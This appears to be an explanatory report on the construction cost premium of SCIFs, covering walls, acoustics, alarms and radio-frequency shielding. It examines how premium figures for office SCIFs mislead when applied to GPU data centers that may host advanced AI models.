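# The construction cost premium of SCIFs, from office suites to GPU data centers

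## What a SCIF is and what its cost is compared with

A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) is a room, suite or whole building that the US government has approved for its most tightly held intelligence. Most SCIFs look like ordinary offices. Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, counts more than ten thousand secure areas of various kinds in the private sector alone, and thinks most people would notice little about them except the strange locks, heavy doors and lack of phones. Most of the extra money goes into things a visitor does not see, such as the layers inside a wall or the checks on the people who built it.

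The cost of SCIF construction now matters to AI developers because *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they keep their most capable models in facilities that follow a subset of the SCIF rules. Those facilities would include data centers full of GPUs, the processors that train and run the models, whereas most published SCIF prices are for offices.

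### The rules and the people who apply them

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified information about intelligence sources, methods or analysis, or derived from them. Its access controls apply in addition to the Confidential, Secret and Top Secret classification levels. A person with a Top Secret clearance cannot see the information in a compartment until the government formally grants them access to that compartment. According to the Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), only SCI needs a SCIF, and other Top Secret material does not.

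*Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), usually called ICD 705, is a three-page directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It allows agencies to process, store, use or discuss SCI only in an accredited SCIF. Every SCIF must meet the same security requirements, so that one agency can use another's without inspecting it again.

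More detailed documents implement the directive. ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), or ICS 705-1, sets out in nine pages what the walls, alarms and locks must achieve. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) runs to more than a hundred pages and covers details such as the thickness of the wallboard and the spacing of the screws. Version 1.5.1 of the specifications was still in force in mid-2026, though Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) describes a revision as forthcoming.

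An accrediting official, whom the head of an intelligence agency appoints to approve SCIFs, decides what a particular SCIF needs. For most military SCIFs, that official is in the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to the Department of Defense's *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012). The official sets the minimum requirements with the help of ODNI's *SCIF Pre-Construction Checklist*, a twenty-page form that records whether the SCIF will fill a building or only part of one, its square footage, whether foreign nationals will work on the other side of its walls, and what security already surrounds it.

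Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that an eavesdropper may be able to read, and TEMPEST is the government's name for studying and controlling them. A certified TEMPEST technical authority reviews the plans and recommends countermeasures, which the accrediting official must approve. The Department of Defense forbids designers to add shielded enclosures, power filters and similar items without that approval because they can be expensive. The department also notes that a SCIF on a military base inside the United States normally only needs its classified equipment and wiring kept apart from the rest. A SCIF off base, or one that shares a wall with a non-government tenant, may need more. Two SCIFs of the same size can therefore have quite different TEMPEST costs, and one may have almost none.

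The official has limited discretion to approve a SCIF that falls short of the standard or exceeds it. An owner who cannot meet a requirement may propose another method that gives equal protection, and needs a waiver if none exists. An owner who wants to exceed the standard also needs a waiver, which the Department of Defense calls a "waiver up", and must document a risk that justifies it. This should in principle discourage unnecessary construction, but its effect in practice is harder to judge because ordinary building codes can also require a wall to exceed the SCIF minimum.

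### Open storage, closed storage and continuous operation

The requirements depend heavily on how compartmented material is protected when the occupants leave. In a SCIF accredited for closed storage, the occupants lock all of this material in approved safes whenever they are not using it. The General Services Administration, the government's property and purchasing agency, approves the safes. Open storage lets the occupants leave the material out, on desks or in machines, behind the SCIF's locked door. Continuous operation means that staff occupy and run the SCIF 24 hours a day.

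Closed storage is the lenient category. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center imposes no forced-entry or acoustic requirements on it if nobody will discuss compartmented information in the space. That would suit the owner of a data center, since people enter the hall to replace parts and seldom hold meetings there.

A hall of running computers is unlikely to qualify, however. The Department of Defense requires "all classified materials, equipment and information" to be locked away. An AI data center holds classified information in the memory and drives of thousands of machines that run through the night, so they can't be put in a safe at the end of the day. An accrediting official might conceivably accept locked racks as an equivalent, because the Technical Specifications allow unconventional methods. But the Technical Specifications also state that some standards depend on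 particular tested equipment, such as the approved combination lock, and that untested equipment can't replace it.

That leaves open storage or continuous operation. Many data centers have someone on duty at all hours, but a crew in a control room across the site would probably not count as continuous operation, because the definition concerns the SCIF itself. The designer would have to put the control room inside the secure perimeter, station cleared people in the hall, or accept open storage.

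### Security in depth

Whether open storage costs much more than continuous operation depends on what surrounds the SCIF. Security in depth is the term for outer layers of protection that make it likelier that someone detects an intruder before he reaches the SCIF. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center asks for at least one layer and lists the acceptable kinds:

- a military base, or a government or contractor compound, with its own response force of US persons
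- a building with separate access controls and alarms
- alarmed and controlled offices next to or around the SCIF
- a fenced compound with a controlled gate

The accrediting official may also accept other arrangements. Security in depth is required abroad but optional inside the United States, where ODNI's standard lets owners who adopt it use less stringent construction and allow guards more time to answer an alarm.

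Open storage without security in depth requires a reinforced perimeter wall with steel mesh or plywood inside it, and guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes. With security in depth, the standard wall is enough and guards have fifteen minutes. Continuous operation inside the United States also requires the standard wall. A large data center usually has a fence and a guarded gate whether or not it is a SCIF, so if the accrediting official accepts them as security in depth, the choice between open storage and continuous operation should make little difference to the walls.

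Security in depth also makes SCIF prices harder to compare. A SCIF on an army base relies on the base's fence and guards, which don't appear in the SCIF's budget. A contractor in a downtown tower who can claim no outer layer of security pays for heavier walls and counts them as SCIF construction. The two rooms may hold the same material, but their prices differ partly because the first SCIF's budget leaves out the base's security.

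### Three numbers called a premium

People who quote the cost of a SCIF may mean any of three quantities. The gross price is the whole cost of a square foot of SCIF, including the ordinary building that would have stood there anyway. The increment is the part that the SCIF requirements add. The premium ratio is that addition as a share of the baseline, meaning the cost of the same building without the requirements:

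increment = gross price − baseline

premium ratio = increment ÷ baseline

Three different numbers, all correct, could be reported as "the SCIF premium" for the same project. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new 5,000-square-foot office costs $400 a square foot to build, or $1,000 if built as a SCIF. A contractor may quote the full $1,000 a square foot for secure space. A budget officer comparing the two designs would find a difference of $600 a square foot. A consultant who wants a figure to apply to other projects would divide $600 by $400 and report a premium of 150 percent. The whole office would cost $5 million, of which $3 million is due to the SCIF rules.

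A cost given as a multiple can also be mistaken for a premium. The SCIF in this example costs 2.5 times as much as the plain office, so its premium ratio is 1.5, or 150 percent. A reader who takes "2.5 times" to mean a premium of 250 percent overstates the SCIF's cost by the full cost of the plain office. Trade writing often gives the cost as a multiple. Fisher, for instance, puts the cost of a compliant area at "several times that of a traditional office space" but does not state the office price.

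The premium ratio also depends on the cost of the baseline office, even when the security work is the same. Adding $600 of security work gives a ratio of 2 for a plain $300 office but 0.75 for an expensive $800 one. The ratio is therefore of little use without the baseline cost.

### Why an office ratio fails for a data center

For an office, the natural baseline is the price per square foot, because tenants want floor space. Developers usually price data centers per megawatt of electrical capacity, because computing needs power and most of the construction money goes on equipment to deliver that power and remove the heat, such as transformers, generators, batteries and chillers. Heat also affects ordinary SCIFs on a smaller scale. The Department of Defense warns that rooms with a lot of network equipment can produce up to five times the heat of a typical office and need their own cooling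 units.

A hypothetical data center with 100,000 square feet of floor space and 50 megawatts of capacity would cost $500 million at $10 million per megawatt, or $5,000 per square foot. Multiplying that cost by the office's premium ratio of 1.5 gives an added cost of $750 million for meeting the SCIF rules. Applying the office's increment of $600 per square foot instead gives $60 million, a premium ratio of 0.12.

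The two answers differ by a factor of 12.5 that has nothing to do with security. The office ratio has the cost of an office in its denominator, so multiplying it by the cost of a data center inflates the increment by the data center's cost per square foot divided by the office's, here $5,000 over $400.

The error is easier to see if the owner doubles the power to 100 megawatts in the same shell. The data center then costs $1 billion, and the office ratio gives a SCIF premium of $1.5 billion, although the perimeter encloses the same floor area. The method also applies the premium to equipment that need not be in the SCIF. The Department of Defense advises designers to keep utilities and general support spaces outside the secure area, so much of the generating and cooling plant, which accounted for a good part of the $500 million, could be outside the SCIF.

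The $60 million is not an estimate for a real hall either, because it is based on an office increment. That increment includes soundproofing for conversations that may never take place in a data hall, and it reflects the many walls and doors of a small suite. A data hall also has far more power and cooling lines crossing its perimeter. If the TEMPEST authority asks for filters on the power supply, they have to carry tens of megawatts, so their cost would grow with the electrical load rather than the floor area.

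## Walls, acoustic treatment, alarms and access control

The Department of Defense tells designers to treat a SCIF's floor and ceiling as part of its perimeter, like the walls, and to address every door, duct and pipe that passes through any of them. The perimeter has to slow down intruders, show signs of tampering, block views from outside and keep conversations from being overheard. Most of the materials are also common in offices and hotels.

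### The walls, floor and ceiling

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center provides drawings of three suggested walls. Wall A, the standard wall, has a frame of 16-gauge steel or two-by-four wooden studs, 16 inches apart. Three layers of five-eighths-inch gypsum wallboard cover the frame, one on the outside and two on the SCIF side. The builder staggers the joints of the two inner layers so that no seam runs through both. Three and a half inches of sound-absorbing material fills the cavity, and fasteners keep it from slumping and leaving a gap at the top. Steel tracks hold the studs at the floor and ceiling, and each track sits in a continuous bead of acoustic sealant.

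Walls B and C are the reinforced versions, for open storage without security in depth. Wall B adds a steel mesh with three-quarter-inch openings, which the builder welds or screws to the inner side of the studs every six inches. Wall C uses half-inch plywood instead, with one layer of wallboard over it and two layers on the outside. The plywood has to be fire-retardant if the building code requires noncombustible construction. Any of the walls may need foil if the TEMPEST authority recommends it.

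All three wall types run from the structural floor to the underside of the floor or roof above, past any raised floor and suspended ceiling. Many office partitions stop at the ceiling tiles, so a person could climb over them and voices could carry over the top. The builder also has to finish and paint the hidden part of the wall, because an inspector can't easily spot a patch on a rough surface. The Department of Defense shows photographs of walls it would reject, including one with unfinished wallboard and an open gap around a duct. Electricians may not cut outlet boxes into the wall, so they mount everything on the surface or build a thin second wall in front to carry the wiring.

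An existing wall of brick, concrete or cinder block can replace these designs if it is substantial enough, so a data center with concrete exterior walls might need little extra work on them. Framed walls in a data hall will probably be much taller than an office's and need thicker studs to keep them from bending, as would ordinary walls of the same height. The Department of Defense accepts that such walls exceed the SCIF standard but expects them to need no waiver, because other building requirements call for the thicker studs.

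A light steel roof could cost more to upgrade than the walls. A square hall of 100,000 square feet with walls 24 feet high has about 30,000 square feet of wall and 100,000 square feet of roof. The roof has to match the walls in resistance to forced entry and, where people discuss classified material, in soundproofing. A concrete roof would probably do so already, but a light steel one might need another layer across the whole hall.

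The heaviest option is a vault, with eight inches of reinforced concrete on every side, or quarter-inch steel plate where the structure can't support concrete. No category of SCIF inside the United States requires a vault as a minimum. Earlier rules were stricter, according to *191 National Business Park* (Prince, 2005), a Penn State thesis about a four-story office building in Maryland whose tenant was the defense contractor Northrop Grumman. The thesis describes eight inches of concrete as the minimum at the time, but Northrop Grumman built its SCIFs with drywall because its on-site guards could respond immediately.

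### Doors, ducts and pipes

A SCIF has only one primary door. It has a combination lock and a deadbolt that meet federal specifications, plus an access control device for daytime use. The owner may add secondary doors if the accrediting official agrees. Emergency exits have no hardware on the outside, and an alarm monitors them at all hours. Every pedestrian door must close by itself and have hinges that cannot be taken apart from the outside.

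Steel doors must be 1¾ inches thick with faces of at least 18-gauge steel, which is an ordinary specification. Soundproofing adds more work. An acoustic door comes as an assembly with its own frame, seals, threshold and hinges that lift the door as it opens. The Department of Defense warns that these assemblies are much heavier than normal doors and need structural support around the frame.

Data halls also need openings wide enough for equipment racks. The department advises against double doors on the perimeter. If designers use them anyway, each leaf needs its own alarm switch. The department allows roll-up doors only in areas where nobody discusses classified information, because builders can't soundproof them. An owner who wants a roll-up loading door into the hall would therefore have to forbid classified conversation there.

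Any duct or vent opening larger than 96 square inches (just under ten inches square) needs a barrier to stop people from crawling through, unless it is less than six inches across in one direction. The usual barrier is a grid of half-inch steel bars, six inches apart, called man bars. Steel mesh also works, as do fixed metal sound baffles with narrow enough gaps. The builder adds a hatch so that an inspector can see the barrier.

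Pipes and conduits that pass through the wall need sealant on both sides. Metal ones may also need grounding or a nonconducting section so that they don't carry signals out. Utilities for other parts of the building can cross the SCIF only if the accrediting official approves a safeguard.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says that electrical utilities "should enter the SCIF at a single point". That is easy in an office suite but fits data centers badly, because they often bring in power along separate routes so that one fault can't shut down the computers. The Department of Defense says that redundant utilities must not run together. The word "should" leaves the accrediting official some room to allow separate entry points, which a large hall would probably need.

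### How the perimeter keeps speech inside

Sound transmission class (STC) is a single number for how well a wall or door blocks sound at the frequencies of speech. It is roughly the number of decibels by which the barrier reduces the sound. SCIF designers use two grades:

| Grade | Rating | What someone outside hears | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound Group 3 | STC 45 or better | Loud speech faintly, without understanding it | The normal SCIF perimeter |
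| Sound Group 4 | STC 50 or better | Very loud sounds, such as brass music, faintly or not at all | Rooms with amplified speech, such as video conference rooms |

Walls usually block less sound on site than in the laboratory because installers leave small gaps. The Department of Defense therefore asks for assemblies with a laboratory rating of at least STC 50 where the perimeter needs 45, and at least 55 where it needs 50. The finished SCIF then undergoes a sound test. If the test uses instruments, a loudspeaker six feet from the wall plays sound at the level of loud speech, and a technician measures how much gets through at several points. If the tester uses noise isolation class, which rates how well sound is blocked between two actual rooms, the perimeter needs a score of 40 for Sound Group 3 and 45 for Sound Group 4.

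A wall transmits sound because air pressure on one face makes the wall vibrate, and the other face moves the air beyond it. A heavier wall vibrates less. In the textbook case, doubling the weight of a single panel cuts the sound by about six decibels, which is why the STC 50 wall has a fourth layer of wallboard. Insulation absorbs sound in the cavity between the two faces. Too much insulation, or spray foam that hardens, can make the wall less effective at blocking sound, presumably because a stiff filling carries vibration from one face to the other.

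Sealant is cheap, but it strongly affects how much sound a wall blocks. A wall that blocks 45 decibels lets through only about 1/32,000 of the sound energy. Installers normally leave a gap of an eighth to a quarter of an inch under each sheet of wallboard. If an eighth-inch gap ran straight through the bottom of a ten-foot wall, it would take up about 1/1,000 of the wall's area. Nearly all the sound that struck the gap would pass through, so the wall would block only about 30 decibels, however good the wallboard. A weak door can undermine an expensive wall in the same way.

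Ducts are harder to soundproof because air has to get through. One solution is a Z-duct, which turns twice as it crosses the wall so that sound hits absorbent surfaces instead of traveling straight out. Another is a silencer, a section of duct with baffles inside. The baffles obstruct the air, and the Department of Defense warns that the extra back pressure can significantly change the ventilation design. The effect would be much greater in a large hall that cools its computers with air than in an office. If water carries most of the heat away, the ducts can be smaller.

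If the construction doesn't block enough sound, the owner can add sound masking. A noise generator feeds speakers, or transducers that shake a wall, door or duct directly, to cover the speech that gets through. The installer turns up the volume until a listener outside can no longer make out the words, then fixes it at that level. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also accepts a fence or protective zone that keeps uncleared people too far from the SCIF to overhear anyone.

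### Whether a data hall needs soundproofing

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center intends the acoustic rules to stop people from accidentally overhearing classified conversations, not to defeat deliberate technical eavesdropping. Soundproofing would probably add little security to a data hall where technicians only replace parts and have to raise their voices over the fans, because there may be no classified conversation to protect.

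Noise from the fans would provide some sound masking at no extra cost. It goes through the wall along with any voices, so a listener outside would have trouble making out the words. But an accrediting official could reasonably refuse to count it, because a masking system has speakers close to the doors and ducts and runs at a fixed volume, while fan noise varies with the load on the computers.

The official has better grounds for relaxing the requirement. Perimeter doors need no acoustic rating if the owner declares the space a non-discussion area, although the Department of Defense also requires an alarm to protect them. The clearest exemption for walls covers only closed storage, and a running data hall is unlikely to qualify. For an open-storage hall, the official would have to accept some other protection, such as distance, or obtain a waiver. A fence could provide enough distance at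 the exterior walls, but not at a wall between the hall and a corridor where uncleared mechanics service the cooling equipment.

With an exemption, the walls would still need three layers of wallboard, which also make them rigid, but the builder could perhaps leave out the insulation and some of the sealant. The bigger savings would come from plain steel doors, ducts with bars but no silencers, and possibly a lighter roof. If the staff need to discuss classified matters, the owner can build a soundproof meeting room inside the SCIF, which would cost far less than soundproofing the whole hall.

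### The alarm system

An intrusion detection system (IDS) protects the SCIF whenever it is unoccupied. The Department of Defense requires one even for SCIFs in continuous operation, so staffing a data hall around the clock would not eliminate the cost of the alarm.

Each perimeter door has a high-security magnetic switch that triggers as the door starts to open, and a motion sensor nearby. Other motion sensors cover any windows within reach and the routes to the classified material. The department does not require complete motion-sensor coverage. In an office, a sensor in the corridor might cover the only route to the safes. In a data hall, every rack may hold classified information and the tall racks block the sensors' view, so the number of sensors would probably grow with the floor area.

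The sensors report to a control unit inside the SCIF, which only SCIF personnel may arm or disarm. An encrypted line connects the unit to a monitoring station, whose employees must be eligible for a Secret clearance. The system needs 24 hours of backup power and may produce no more than one false alarm in 30 days for each separately controlled area. To test a motion sensor, someone repeatedly takes four steps at one step per second, from different directions, and the alarm must go off in at least three of every four trials.

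The installation must also comply with UL 2050, the standard for alarms that protect classified material from the product-testing company Underwriters Laboratories. The company gives the standard only to firms that can show they work in national industrial security. This presumably narrows the choice of installers and makes competitive bids harder to get, but it is hard to say by how much.

Guards have 15 minutes to respond to an alarm, or five for open storage without security in depth. Their wages are an operating cost, but a remote data center under the five-minute limit might have to build a guard post near the hall. A cleared person must also arrive, normally within an hour, to inspect the inside of the SCIF and reset the system.

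### Locks, readers and vestibules

Ideally, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a cleared person at the entrance recognizes everyone who comes in. Where nobody can watch the door continuously, an automated system must check two of the following: a badge, a personal code, or a physical feature such as a fingerprint. The system may admit no more than one unauthorized person in 10,000 and turn away no more than one authorized person in 1,000. Manufacturers must certify these rates in writing.

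None of this equipment can secure an empty SCIF, so the last person out has to lock the combination lock and arm the alarm. Only the primary door needs a combination lock, so the lock can be a small purchase, but a commercial electronic lock can't replace it.

Designers should also put a vestibule at the entrance where practical, so that someone passing an open door can't see or hear what is inside. Its inner door usually forms the secure perimeter and carries the acoustic rating. The floor space a vestibule takes up noticeably raises the cost per square foot of a small suite, but not of a data hall.

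### What the parts cost

The quantities a builder has to buy depend on different features of the SCIF:

| Item | What determines the quantity |
|---|---|
| Studs, wallboard, insulation, mesh or plywood | Length and height of the perimeter walls |
| Extra layers on the roof or floor | Floor area |
| Door assemblies, closers and alarm switches | Number of doors |
| Card readers and keypads | Number of entrances |
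| Bars, silencers and inspection hatches | Number and size of ducts |
| Motion sensors | Doors, reachable windows and routes to classified material |
| Primary combination lock, alarm control unit and encrypted line | Usually one of each per SCIF |

Public prices for individual components are scarce and old. The most specific wall price comes from *DCID 1/21 Quick Reference SCIF Construction Guide* (Schneider, 1999), an Air Force Materiel Command office's checklist for an earlier set of SCIF rules. In April 1999, an eight-foot-high wall with staggered studs, insulation and half-inch wallboard on each side cost $19.10 per linear foot, including installation and finishing. Each staggered stud touches only one face of the wall, which reduces the vibration carried across. A second layer of wallboard cost about 75 cents per square foot. Both figures are national averages from the Means guide,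 a standard reference for construction prices.

Adding a second layer to one side of that wall gives it as many layers as Wall A and brings its cost to $25.10 per linear foot. A square office of 5,000 square feet has about 283 feet of perimeter, so its walls would have cost about $7,100, or $1.42 per square foot of floor. Even if prices have tripled since 1999 and the wall must be 12 feet high to reach the structure above, the cost is only about $6.40 per square foot of floor, and the owner would have spent some of that on ordinary walls anyway. Wallboard is therefore too small an expense to make a SCIF cost several times as much as an office.

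Ventilation can add more than the man bars. Prince priced the secure ductwork for one room at $7,360 if the builder installed it from the start, or $7,500 as a retrofit. The man bars accounted for $560 and a Z-duct for $510. Most of the rest was for ordinary parts, such as air-control boxes and diffusers, that many unclassified rooms also need. But the total also includes $2,330 to make and install a return duct, which the existing room did not have. Offices often return air through the space above the ceiling tiles, and a SCIF wall blocks that route. If the return duct counts as a security cost, the added cost for this room was about $3,400, over three times the price of the bars and Z-duct. The retrofit figure leaves out the extra planning, so it probably understates the cost of adding security late.

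A SCIF's construction price may not include alarm equipment. Military planners have to settle who will fund the electronic security system, according to WBDG's *Secure Facilities and Spaces* (2016), a set of training slides. Two SCIFs with identical equipment could report different construction costs if a separate budget pays for the alarms and access readers in only one of them.

### What a commercial data center already buys

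Commercial data centers also have badge readers, alarms, cameras and staff to monitor them. In *Securing Data Centers*, a white paper for the Security Industry Association trade group, Dunton (2025) describes an old rule of thumb that put physical security at 1 to 1.5 percent of the construction budget. She considers the rule outdated because many projects now need more. She puts typical spending at 5 percent or less, and sometimes under 1 percent for major companies that build at scale. She gives no project data for these percentages, so they are best read as the impressions of people in the industry.

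For a $500 million, 100,000-square-foot data center, a security budget of 1 to 1.5 percent is $5 million to $7.5 million, or $50 to $75 per square foot. It is not clear what this would cover. Dunton notes that fences, gates and bollards usually come under general construction, while the security team handles access control, video and alarms. Like the office ratio, the rule ties security spending to the cost of power and cooling equipment, so adding electrical capacity to a building would raise its security budget even if it had no more doors to secure. This may partly explain why the share falls below 1 percent on the largest projects.

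Much of the commercial equipment should be useful in a SCIF. The site already has backup power, and the readers may already check both a badge and a code or fingerprint. The SCIF would still need federally approved locks and deadbolts, door switches of the required grade, a control unit inside the perimeter, an encrypted line and a UL 2050 installation. These additions cost little compared with a data center.

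Making the two systems work together could be harder. Dunton describes operators who want their alarms, cameras, radios and access control on one platform, often with remote monitoring. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center allows a networked alarm system, but the host computer must be in a locked room that only SCI-cleared people may enter unescorted, and the system's connections must be isolated from other traffic. The Department of Defense also bars security cameras inside SCIFs, so an operator who normally films the aisles between the racks would need another way to monitor them.

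An owner might find it simpler to install a separate system for the SCIF than to adapt the commercial one. Under the old rule, buying the whole commercial security package a second time would add another $50 to $75 per square foot in this example. The actual cost should be lower, because the second system would not need its own cameras or visitor desk.

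## Radio-frequency shielding

Wallboard and insulation can muffle voices and slow an intruder, but radio waves pass through them easily. If the TEMPEST authority concludes that an eavesdropper could pick up signals from the computers inside, the builder may have to line the wall with foil or put a complete metal room inside the building. The choice between the two probably affects the price of a SCIF more than its locks, alarms and wallboard do.

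### How computers leak information

A computer handles data by switching electric currents on and off, up to billions of times a second. Every change in a current sends out some energy as radio waves. Their pattern depends partly on the data, so someone with a sensitive receiver may be able to reconstruct the data. *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* (Bonham and Brown) traces the discovery of these emissions to World War II, when engineers at Bell Labs found that signals from their encryption devices revealed patterns in the messages.

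Signals can also escape along metal, because a power cable or water pipe near a computer picks up a faint copy of the computer's signals and can carry it out of the building. Radio waves weaken as they spread through the air, but a signal on a wire mostly stays on the wire, so it may remain readable much farther away.

The cheapest countermeasure is to keep red cables, which carry unencrypted classified information, away from black cables, which carry only encrypted or unclassified information. *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)*, a briefing for Navy engineers (Lynch and Heup, 2024), recommends separating red and black cables by 39 inches if neither runs through steel or iron conduit, 9 inches if one does and 3 inches if both do. Optical fiber needs no separation because it carries light instead of current. Data centers already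 use a lot of fiber, so this measure should add little to the cost of a GPU hall.

Distance from eavesdroppers can also reduce the need for shielding. The TEMPEST authority determines the inspectable space, the area around the equipment where eavesdropping is impractical or where someone has the legal authority to find and remove a listening device. If the signals are too weak to use at the edge of that space, the SCIF may need no shielding. The Navy's checklist therefore covers the distance from the SCIF to the base boundary in each direction and whether foreign nationals occupy any place within 200 meters. A fenced data center on a large site should have a large inspectable space.

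### How metal stops a radio wave

A radio wave that strikes a sheet of metal pushes the metal's electrons back and forth. The moving electrons emit their own wave, which reflects most of the energy and cancels most of the original wave on the far side. The part that enters the metal fades as its energy turns into heat.

Engineers measure this fading by the skin depth, the distance over which the field falls to about 37 percent of its strength. Aluminum's skin depth is about 0.0026 millimeters at 1 gigahertz (GHz), or a billion cycles per second, and kitchen foil is several times thicker. At 1 kilohertz (kHz), or a thousand cycles per second, the skin depth is about 2.6 millimeters, so foil does little to stop a slowly changing magnetic field. Steel works better at low frequencies because it is magnetic, which makes its skin depth much shorter.

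At high frequencies, gaps in the shield usually matter more than the thickness of the metal. A slot leaks strongly once it is about half a wavelength long, even if it is too narrow to see through. An eight-foot joint between two sheets that don't touch is half a wavelength long at about 60 MHz, well below the frequencies that phones use. At 10 GHz, a gap 0.6 inches long is enough. The builder therefore has to connect every sheet electrically to its neighbors, and most of the skill in shielding goes into seams, doors and pipes.

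### What 40 and 100 decibels mean

Attenuation is the reduction in a signal's power, and engineers express it in decibels (dB):

attenuation in dB = 10 × log₁₀ (power without the shield ÷ power with the shield)

To measure shielding, a technician records how strongly a receiver picks up a transmitter in open space, then repeats the measurement with the shield between them. The difference is expressed in decibels, which are logarithmic. A 40 dB shield lets through one ten-thousandth of the power, while a 100 dB shield lets through one ten-billionth, a million times less.

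Decibels also allow a comparison of shielding with distance. In open space, the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance, so moving 100 times farther away reduces it by 40 dB. An eavesdropper who could read an unshielded computer from 300 feet away would have to come within about three feet of one behind a 40 dB shield. With a 100 dB shield, the distance would be about 0.04 inches, which is too close to reach from outside the wall.

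Having 300 feet of controlled ground around a data center thus protects it about as much as 40 dB of shielding would protect an office whose neighbor sits three feet from the computers. This is the best argument against shielding a remote hall. It doesn't apply to signals on power cables and pipes, which weaken much less on the way to the fence, so the owner might still need to treat the cables and pipes.

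### Foil in the wall or a metal room

The Technical Specifications show foil between two layers of wallboard on the SCIF side of the wall. The foil turns the corner at the floor and ceiling and continues for six to eight inches, according to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*. If the roof is a metal deck, builders often connect the foil to it. A data hall's light steel roof needs extra layers for soundproofing, but it might already provide part of the shield if its sheets make good electrical contact.

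The stricter grade follows NSA 94-106, a National Security Agency specification that is not public. It calls for a metal enclosure on all six sides, with attenuation of up to 100 dB and requirements from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. Builders usually assemble the enclosure from modular panels but can also weld it from steel sheet. Every door, cable, duct and pipe needs its own treatment.

| | Foil in an ordinary wall | Metal room to NSA 94-106 |
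|---|---|---|
| Surfaces | Walls in the Technical Specifications; all six sides in new Navy SCIFs | All six sides |
| Material | Aluminum or copper foil, with film on any windows | Modular metal panels or welded steel |
| Performance | No figure in the Technical Specifications | Up to 100 dB, with requirements from 1 kHz to 10 GHz |
| Doors | Steel, preferably a ready-made shielded assembly | Shielded assembly with metal contact all the way around |
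| Cables, ducts and pipes | Often only grounding or a nonconducting section | A filter or waveguide at each opening |

Project documents sometimes cite both standards for the same room, and an article in In Compliance Magazine warns that this can lead to large cost overruns. The article was written by an employee of ETS-Lindgren, which makes shielded rooms and so has a commercial reason to stress the limits of foil, but its technical case is persuasive. The manufacturer's data for the foil named in the Technical Specifications show less than 100 dB of attenuation above 1.5 GHz, and the test appears to have used a small sample mounted on a steel enclosure. In a real wall, the screws for the next layer of wallboard go through the foil.

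Lynch and Heup also warn against foil-backed wallboard. A single layer shielded very poorly in repeated tests, presumably because the foil stops at the edge of each board and leaves a long slot at every joint. They prefer a separate layer of foil, which the installer can overlap and tape.

A well-made foil enclosure that covers all six sides falls between these two grades. Davis Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements*, a builder's guide, sets a target of at least 40 dB from 10 kHz to 10 GHz. It calls for conductive tape on the seams, conductive caulk at the edges and a common ground for all the metal. Some builders use continuous 26-gauge steel sheet, about half a millimeter thick, instead of foil or on top of it.

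Doors are hard to shield because they have to open. In one common design, a metal blade around the edge of the door slides between springy metal contacts in the frame. The blade needs a raised sill, which makes accessibility rules hard to meet. Lynch and Heup note that doors with pneumatic seals usually meet the rules for emergency exits. Contractors sometimes add conductive gaskets to ordinary doors instead, but these doors do not test as well as ready-made shielded doors, according to Adamo Security's *Best practices for navigating TEMPEST requirements throughout the project life cycle*.

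Testing requirements, and therefore testing costs, depend partly on which agency sponsors the SCIF. Davis Construction describes third-party testing as mandatory. But the Central Intelligence Agency told contractors in May 2025 that it accredits spaces built to its standards without TEMPEST testing and does not need companies to pay for their own. The agency's statement appears in the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Public Meeting Report* (2025), the minutes of a committee of agencies and contractors.

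Prices for the shielding are harder to find. Davis Construction and In Compliance Magazine warn about its effect on budgets but give no price per square foot, and the Army Corps of Engineers accounts for it with a factor in its cost formula. The area to be shielded is easier to estimate. A square hall of 100,000 square feet with 24-foot walls has about 230,000 square feet of surface, including the floor and roof. Lynch and Heup say that a floor slab resting on the ground may not need complete shielding, which could reduce the total to 130,000. Foil on the walls alone would cover only 30,000 square feet. A price "per square foot" is therefore ambiguous unless the seller says whether it refers to the area of the shield or of the floor. An owner could also shield individual racks instead of the hall.

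### Power cables and fiber

A wire that passes through a shield can undo much of the shielding. The part inside picks up signals and carries them through the opening, and the part outside radiates them. A power-line filter prevents this with coils and capacitors. The coils let the slow 60-hertz supply current through but resist rapid changes, and the capacitors divert those changes into the metal enclosure.

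A filter must be large enough for the hall's full electrical load. It also needs a continuous metal wall around it to work well, because radio waves can otherwise bypass it and reach the cable outside. According to *In Compliance Magazine*, filters in a room with foil only on its walls may reduce the signals on the cable but add little to the room's overall shielding.

Optical fiber is much easier to bring through the shield because the glass does not conduct electricity. It can pass through a narrow metal tube in the shield without carrying radio signals out. Some fiber cables contain steel armor or metal strengthening wires, which the installer has to remove or stop at the shield. A data hall that sends all its network traffic over fiber would need electrical filters mainly for power, lighting, alarms and building controls.

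### Air vents and pipes as waveguides

Air and water need openings in the shield, but these can still block radio waves if they are narrow and deep enough. Such an opening acts as a waveguide, a metal tube that carries only radio waves above a certain frequency, called the cutoff. Waves below the cutoff are too long to fit across the tube, so they die away rapidly inside it.

For a round pipe full of air, with an inside diameter of *d*, the cutoff frequency is:

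cutoff frequency = 1.841 × speed of light ÷ (π × *d*)

With the diameter in inches, this comes to about 6.92 ÷ *d* GHz. To block a 10 GHz signal, the pipe must be narrower than 0.69 inches. It should be narrower still, because a wave just below the cutoff fades slowly. The attenuation in a pipe of length *L*, for a signal of frequency *f*, is approximately:

attenuation in dB = 32 × (*L* ÷ *d*) × √(1 − (*f* ÷ cutoff frequency)²)

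A half-inch pipe has a cutoff of 13.8 GHz. At 10 GHz, it attenuates a signal by about 22 dB per half inch of length, so a pipe 2.3 inches long reaches 100 dB. Lynch and Heup's rule of thumb is to make the pipe seven times as long as its inside diameter. For the half-inch pipe, that is 3.5 inches, which provides about 155 dB.

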